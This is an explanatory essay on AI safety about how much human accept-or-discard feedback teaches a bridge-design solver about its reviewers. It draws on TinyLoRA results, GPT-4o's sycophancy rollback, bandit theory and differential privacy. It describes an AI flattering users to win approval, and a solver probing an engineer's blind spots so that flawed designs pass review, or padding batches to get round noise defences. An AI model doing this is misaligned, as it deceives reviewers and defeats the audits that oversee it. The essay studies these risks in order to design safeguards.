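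This warning contains the main objection to the comparison, which is that a reward carries few bits but all of them concern success at the task. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) explains how that could make up for the small quantity. A model trained on worked solutions can't separate the steps that matter from the author's phrasing, so it has to absorb both. A model trained with rewards makes several attempts at each problem. Features that help tend to appear in the successful attempts, so their effect accumulates, while irrelevant features appear in successes and failures alike and cancel out. The 98-bit edit to a bridge description had the same weakness as a worked solution, since most of its bits were about wording.

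Both sides agree that the number of bits limits how much a model can learn from its rewards. The open question is how much a model needs to learn before its behaviour changes, which depends on what it could already do.

### Twenty-six bytes

Morris and colleagues measured how small the change can be. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with about 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. The model attempted each of 7,500 training problems four times in each of three passes. A program rewarded an attempt only if its final answer exactly matched the correct one. The 90,000 attempts therefore provided at most about 90,000 bits of reward.

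TinyLoRA adds adjustments to a model's weight matrices, each built from random patterns that stay fixed during training. Training sets only a few numbers, which control how much of each pattern to mix in, and many layers can share the same numbers. The best-known run trained 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits) at 16 bits each.

The table gives the share of test problems that the model solved. The researchers tried several learning rates for each size, kept the best, and averaged over three runs.

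| Trained parameters | Right-or-wrong rewards | Supervised training on worked answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training even a single parameter raised the score by about four points. Supervised training needed changes 100 to 1,000 times as large to match the performance of training with rewards.

So 208 bits were enough to turn a model that failed on nearly a quarter of the problems into one that failed on a tenth. That is too few bits to hold a course in arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training changed mainly its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. The clearest example is the single parameter, which has only 65,536 possible values if it too takes up 16 bits. The better version of the model was then one of 65,536 variants, and anyone could have found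 it by trying them all.

Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Larger models, which presumably already know more, needed smaller changes to get most of the benefit. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and a Llama model hardly improved with fewer than five. The Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

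The gain from 76% to 91% probably exaggerates what the model learned. In a second experiment, with harder training problems and a different test procedure, the untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raised this to 91.8%. Part of the 15-point gain may come from how the first experiment prompted or scored the untrained model. But the second experiment also included harder tests. Across all six tests, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 55.2% with full training, so training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the gain from full training. The untrained and fully trained scores come from other researchers. All the tests were in mathematics, and the results may not hold for other subjects.

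These sizes are worrying for the footbridge engineer, whose twenty weights, at eight levels each, hold 60 bits. 26 bytes could store them three times over. A solver would also need an existing ability that those bits could switch on, such as a sense of how different kinds of reviewer react to a drawing. If it had one, a few dozen well-chosen bits might be enough to fit it to this engineer.

The rewards in these experiments came from checking answers against a key, without any human judgment. The few bits that mattered were therefore about mathematics, and the model could not earn more reward by pleasing someone. Training on a log of an engineer's decisions is different because it rewards the model for output the engineer approves of.

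### Thumbs up for flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on approval. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

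The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Pressing one is a small accept-or-discard decision that conveys at most one bit and gives no reason. OpenAI considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a model can get more approval by agreeing more often.

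The update combined the thumbs data with several other changes, including fresher data and a different use of the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. No published experiment removed only the thumbs data, so its share of the effect is unknown.

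Before release, the new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. This is close to the failed audit that Kumar and Garrabrant feared. The training had rewarded approval and the trial measured it, so the trial was a poor way to find out whether the model had become too eager to please.

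The case of GPT-4o differs from that of a restricted solver in two ways. OpenAI pooled responses from ChatGPT's enormous number of users, so the total number of bits may have been large even though each press carried very little information. A single engineer supplies far fewer bits. The more important difference is what the model could already do. GPT-4o had already learned how to flatter from a vast amount of human writing, which is full of compliments, reassurance and agreement, so the rewards only had to make it flatter more often.

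A solver trained only on loads, materials and river levels would not have learned to flatter. It could still drift towards drawings that hide weak joints, because the engineer accepts more of them, but it would have to find each such trick by proposing designs and having them accepted or discarded. A solver built on a general language model would start with the same range of behaviour as GPT-4o, including flattery, and a few of the engineer's decisions might be enough to bring out whichever behaviour gets designs accepted.

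## Whether accept-or-discard is a narrow enough channel for a restricted solver

The builder of a restricted solver for footbridges has to decide whether the solver should see the engineer's decisions. The argument for letting the solver see them has five premises.

1. Each decision carries at most one bit.
2. People make only a limited number of decisions.
3. Nothing else about those people reaches the solver.
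4. The solver cannot choose its proposals in order to learn about them.
5. A harmful human model needs more bits than the decisions supply.

Each decision reveals at most one bit, so the number of decisions limits the total information they can reveal. This limit holds whatever the solver proposes, so banning experiments only adds a margin of safety. The argument depends much more on whether the decisions are the only source of information, and on how few bits would be enough for a harmful model.

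### The one-bit limit

The answer alone provably carries at most one bit, but interfaces often pass on more than the answer. If the log also records the engineer's delay to the nearest second, up to a minute, there are 120 possible records instead of two, and the maximum rises to 6.9 bits. Real delays carry far less information than that, but they are easy to use. In simulations, Li and colleagues' method did about as well when it was not told how much of each delay was spent taking in the options. Sawarni and colleagues proved that delays also help when the learner does not choose which options people see.

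An engineer who can leave a design unanswered has three possible responses, which raises the maximum information per design to 1.58 bits. The timing of the answers can reveal more. The interface can easily prevent both by counting an unanswered design as a discard and holding the day's answers until six o'clock, then releasing them in the order in which the solver submitted the designs. The solver then has to wait until evening, and some of its discards mean only that the engineer was out.

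### Three totals

The protection from the one-bit limit depends on the number of decisions. The table assumes that people accept 10% of designs, so each decision reveals at most 0.47 bits on average.

| Case | Decisions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| One session, after which the solver's memory is erased | 50 | 23 bits |
| Ten engineers, 40 decisions a day for 250 days | 100,000 | 46,900 bits |
| A public service, a million users making 20 decisions each, in one day | 20 million | 9.4 million bits |

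One session can reveal at most 23 bits, well below the 60 bits in one engineer's priorities. If the engineer's errors are as large as the spread in value, each decision carries at most about 0.14 bits and the whole session about 7, enough to settle roughly two of the twenty weights. A solver that already had records of a thousand engineers could use the same 7 bits to narrow the match to about eight of them. Erasing the solver's memory must include erasing the project folder, because the designs saved there show what the engineer accepted.

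**Ten engineers for a year.** Most of the 46,900 bits cannot be about priorities. Even if every design lay exactly at the bar, the earlier Fisher information formula implies that each engineer's 10,000 decisions would shrink the uncertainty about each weight by a factor of about 18. That is 4.2 bits per weight, 83 per engineer and about 830 for the office. Random errors and answers that an observer could have predicted account for the rest of the ceiling.

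At the naive ceiling of 98 bits each, about 480 edits would match the year's 46,900 bits. But most of an edit's 98 bits are about wording. In the earlier example, an edit revealed 3.1 bits about priorities, or 1.5 if half the edits were corrections that anyone would make. Each engineer would make 48 of the 480 edits, revealing between 70 and 150 bits about their priorities if later edits reveal as much as the first. They probably reveal less, since an engineer may keep fixing the same thing. So 48 edits and 10,000 decisions could reveal similar amounts about one engineer's priorities. At the rates assumed earlier, the office would spend about 580 hours on the edits and 20,000 on the decisions.

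In one day, users' decisions on a public service can reveal up to 200 times as much as the office's ceiling for a whole year. Each user contributes at most 9.4 bits a day, but the decisions of similar users add up. Services also have a commercial reason to make each decision more informative. According to Jackson and colleagues, GitHub Copilot's filter hid suggestions that scored below 15%. A suggestion with a 2% chance of acceptance yields at most 0.14 bits, and one with a 25% chance yields up to 0.81, so hiding the suggestions least likely to be accepted raises the average number of bits from each one shown.

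### What else reaches the solver

A solver can also pick up information about people from its training data and its tasks. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) considers an AI system that is meant to answer questions honestly but might learn to predict what a human would say. Hiding information about humans could make predicting human answers harder than answering honestly. Christiano thinks some leakage is inevitable, because the things people make contain clues about how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He thinks moderate leakage might be fine but would be uncomfortable relying on that.

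Christiano worries more broadly about "security through obscurity", because a design that is safe only while certain facts stay hidden becomes less safe as the system gets better at working them out. Once a blind spot is known, an engineer can't easily replace it the way people replace a leaked password. Christiano would rather have methods that work even if the system has a good model of humans, though he allows that hiding information might be worth reconsidering if everything else failed.

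The designers of a restricted solver can limit what it knows about people by choosing what it learns from. Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system that trains in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one that trains on human text and video. A footbridge solver that learned from physics simulations would still pick up a little about people in general from its tasks, such as from the height of handrails, but almost nothing about the individual engineer. A solver built on a language model violates the premise, because it has learned from human text before the engineer judges any designs.

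A comment under Christiano's post describes one way builders could test how much a solver has picked up. A second system tries to extract the hidden facts from the solver's internal states, and training continues until the second system fails. The second system must not already know the facts, or its success wouldn't show that the solver had picked them up. This is a serious problem for facts about humans in general, since nobody can rerun the training in a world where humans are different, but less so for one engineer's priorities. Builders could run the solver with many simulated engineers who weight their priorities differently, and measure how well the second system recovers those weights.

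### Learning without experiments

The ban on choosing proposals in order to learn may fail to keep the solver ignorant, because ordinary variety in the work can teach it what experiments would. Researchers study this with contextual bandits, problems in which a learner picks an option for a new case each round. A greedy learner always picks the option that currently looks best and never tries another just to learn more.

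Suppose the engineer accepts 30% of trusses and 50% of arches, but after a few unlucky early results the solver estimates only 20% for arches. If every site suits both types, a greedy solver will keep proposing trusses and never correct its estimate. If some sites have no room for a truss, it has to propose arches there, and the engineer's answers correct the estimate.

*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, 2017) showed that a greedy learner's regret can grow as slowly as the best possible learner's when the cases are random enough. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) showed the stronger result that, under such conditions, the greedy method almost matches any other algorithm on the same problem. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) proved a similar result for greedy learners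 that receive their data in batches, so a greedy learner can still do well when answers are delayed.

As with duels, a solver can have low regret without learning every weight. This is only slightly reassuring, because a solver that reliably finds what the engineer will accept already has the kind of human model that weakens an audit. A ban on experiments therefore protects the engineer mainly when the sites are very similar.

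### What a harmful model needs

The 2ᵏ bound and the password example showed that a few bits can matter a great deal, but decisions may still reveal less than they seem to. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than the person's behaviour, so nobody can work out both from behaviour without extra assumptions. For example, an engineer who discards every timber bridge may dislike timber or may wrongly believe that it rots within ten years, and the log would look the same in both cases.

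Accept-or-discard decisions don't reveal the engineer's reasons, but this is no reassurance with a restricted solver, which can get its designs accepted just by predicting that the engineer will discard timber. The decisions are direct evidence of what passes review, including the reviewer's mistakes, but only indirect evidence of which designs are good. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits concerns this difference.

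A solver could find a blind spot like the overlooked weak joint from few decisions. If the engineer never checks one of twenty kinds of structural detail, identifying which one takes 4.3 bits, or about 16 decisions at 0.28 bits each, so a single session could be enough. The solver would have to submit designs with flaws in different places and see which ones passed. An automatic strength check before the engineer's review would catch many of these designs, and the solver would then gain nothing by submitting them. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly suggest that some existing safety methods might work without human models if purely algorithmic feedback replaced human feedback. No automatic check exists for looks, or for flaws that the simulation leaves out.

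So we can't tell from the number of bits alone whether a model is harmful. Fifty decisions are probably safe if the solver learned only physics and its designs pass an independent check, but they may be too many if it has already learned persuasive tricks.

### Ways to narrow the channel

Designers who find the channel too wide can narrow it in several ways. The table shows five of them applied to the example of ten engineers over a year, again at a 10% acceptance rate.

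| Measure | Ceiling | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46,900 bits | |
| Never return decisions to the solver | 0 bits directly | The solver never improves |
| Erase its memory after every 50 decisions | 23 bits at any one time | It starts again every session |
| Fix the whole year's proposals in advance | About 2,100 bits, if the engineers make no mistakes | It can't respond to a discard |
| Report only totals for batches of 40 | About 7,400 bits | It can't tell which designs passed |
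| Flip one answer in four at random | About 7,000 bits | It needs at least four times as many decisions |

The engineer can keep the good designs without ever returning the decisions to the solver. The solver then learns nothing from the choices, but they can't be used to improve it either. At a 10% acceptance rate and twelve minutes a drawing, the engineer reads for two hours on average to find each acceptable bridge. If feedback raised the rate to 50%, the reading would take 24 minutes.

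Some information still gets back to the solver through its developers, by the outer-loop optimisation Kumar and Garrabrant describe. GitHub reports in *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* that it trains dozens of candidate models a month, tries the most promising ones on a small share of live requests, and tracks how often users accept or hide the suggestions. Picking one candidate out of 36 passes on at most 5.2 bits, however many user decisions went into the choice, and a year of monthly choices passes on at most 62 bits. But GitHub also targets fixes at specific feedback from developers, which can pass on much more.

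If the solver's memory is erased after each session, it can still adapt within a session, but the engineer has to teach it the same lessons each time. Erasure limits what the solver has learned at any moment, but a solver that can find a blind spot in 16 decisions can find it again in every session. Someone also has to delete the logs, or a later model could learn from all the sessions at once.

**Fixing proposals in advance.** The solver submits its whole list before the engineer sees any of it, so it can't base later proposals on her earlier decisions. The counting bound for fixed designs then limits the channel to about 210 bits per engineer. But an engineer who discards the first truss because of its pier may have to read forty more trusses with piers.

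Reporting only totals narrows the channel. After a batch of 40 designs, the solver receives a single number, such as "four accepted". The total has 41 possible values, so it carries at most 5.4 bits. At a 10% acceptance rate it carries about 3 bits, compared with 19 for the separate answers. A solver could get around this by filling a batch with 40 copies of one truss, which would turn the total into a fairly precise rating of that truss, so someone else has to mix the batches. The solver can't tell which four designs in a mixed batch passed, so it takes much longer to learn which features helped.

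**Keeping edits on the human side.** Engineers can correct an accepted design in their own drawing software without sending the new version back, which withholds up to 98 bits from the solver for each five-word edit. The interface should also withhold the size of the edit, because it works as a rough score. Without the corrections, the solver repeats its faults, and its log can be misleading. If an engineer accepts a bridge and then removes the pier, the log shows only that a bridge with a pier was accepted.

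### Random flips and differential privacy

The interface can also report some answers falsely to the solver, while the engineer's real decision still determines what gets built. This method, called randomised response, comes from surveys on sensitive subjects. *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response* (Ligett, 2016) describes a standard version.

1. Toss a coin. If it lands tails, report the true answer.
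2. If it lands heads, toss again and report "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

The first toss makes half the reports true, and half of the rest are true by chance, so three in four are correct and one in four is flipped. A report now carries at most 1 − H(0.25) = 0.19 bits about the true answer, or at most 0.07 bits if the engineer accepts 10% of designs.

The flips also guarantee differential privacy, which for a single answer means that no report is more than e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under the other. Here the probability of reporting "yes" is ¾ if the truth is "yes" and ¼ if it is "no". The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and at ε = 0 the reports would be pure noise. Ligett takes the proof from Dwork and Roth's textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*.

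Repetition weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. Suppose two sets of priorities would lead to opposite answers on twenty designs. The flipped reports can then favour one set over the other by a factor of up to 3²⁰, or 3.5 billion, and will typically favour the true one by a factor of about 59,000. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) worked out exactly how far such guarantees can weaken under repeated questions, and constructed a case that reaches this limit.

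A solver could exploit this by submitting the same truss repeatedly. After eleven reports with fresh coin tosses, the majority is wrong only 3.4% of the time. The interface can prevent this by storing its first report and repeating it. *ReBound* (Lahjouji and He, 2026) develops this idea for analysts who ask a database a series of related questions, reusing earlier noisy results where it can, with little or no further loss of privacy. Reuse helps less when the solver submits twenty different bridges, because the report on each one gives new evidence about the same priorities.

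The flips slow learning without stopping it. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, studied flipped comparisons between pairs of answers. If each report is true with probability α, n comparisons are worth about

(2α − 1)² · n

unflipped ones. With a quarter of the reports flipped, 10,000 count as 2,500. With 45% flipped, they count as 100. For accept-or-discard decisions the loss is greater when acceptances are rare. At a design with a 10% chance of acceptance, flipping a quarter of the reports cuts the Fisher information to about a ninth.

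A trusted intermediary could see the true decisions and add noise only to what the solver finally learns. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, compared this with adding noise to each answer separately by sometimes flipping it. With a hundred times as much data, the extra error from noise falls to a tenth if answers are flipped separately, and to a hundredth if the intermediary adds the noise at the end. Using an intermediary therefore loses less accuracy, but someone has to hold the full log.

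Differential privacy also has a different aim from a restricted solver. Ligett describes it as a promise to each individual that no outcome becomes much more or less likely if they leave the database. A public service with a million users could keep that promise to each of them while its solver still built an accurate model of what people in general approve of and overlook.

### Fewer bits, less useful

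Each of these measures also deprives the solver of information that would make it more useful. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even a system that had mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing would not by itself produce a better future, because someone would have to turn what people want into tasks that make no reference to people. Written specifications tend to leave out things people care about, and modelling humans may be the best way to do some tasks well.

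A written brief can supply part of what is missing. An engineer who writes down all twenty weights, at eight levels each, gives the solver 60 bits at once, more than 50 decisions could. The brief describes what the engineer wants from a bridge without revealing which flaws the engineer tends to miss, whereas a log of decisions reveals some of both. If the aim is to keep information about people from the solver, the brief is therefore probably safer than a log with the same number of bits. But the brief is incomplete, since few people could state twenty weights accurately, and an engineer who discards a bridge that fits the brief has found something it left out.

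Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher (not the Shah of the comparison experiments), disagreed with Kumar and Garrabrant's post when it appeared. *Scott and Rohin doublecrux on AI with human models* (2021) announced a public conversation between Shah and Garrabrant, which took place that February. Shah mainly argued that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task and much less on the source of its feedback. For example, physics requires little knowledge of people compared with marketing, which requires a great deal. On this view, a footbridge solver is fairly safe because of its subject, and the exact form of the engineer's response matters less.

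Shah conceded during the conversation that, while feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, feedback on how a system reasons carries much more information about the people who give it. Shah guessed, with an admittedly invented number, that adding feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten. In marketing it would add perhaps 1%. Accept-or-discard decisions are feedback on results alone, which counts in their favour. But because nobody corrects the solver's reasoning, the solver could reach good-looking bridges by methods that no engineer would approve of.

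Garrabrant's case for avoiding human models had changed since 2019, and the main reason was now that a system without them is easier to oversee. Inspectors may one day be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. Garrabrant thought it would be much harder to tell whether a system that thinks about people is doing so legitimately or to manipulate them. If that is right, the total number of bits matters less than whether the accept-or-discard decisions lead the solver to model its reviewer at all. Training that rewards acceptance gives the solver an incentive to do so, even if each decision carries only a fraction of a bit.

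Both thought that an approach without human models would probably fail. Shah preferred to put the effort into human oversight, judging it more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant replied that the two approaches have different kinds of risk and that far fewer people were working on avoiding human models. Shah also doubted that the protection would last as systems became more capable. A system somewhat smarter than people might well be safe because it knew little about them, but a vastly smarter one that wanted more resources would have a reason to learn about them and could do so quickly from whatever evidence it had.
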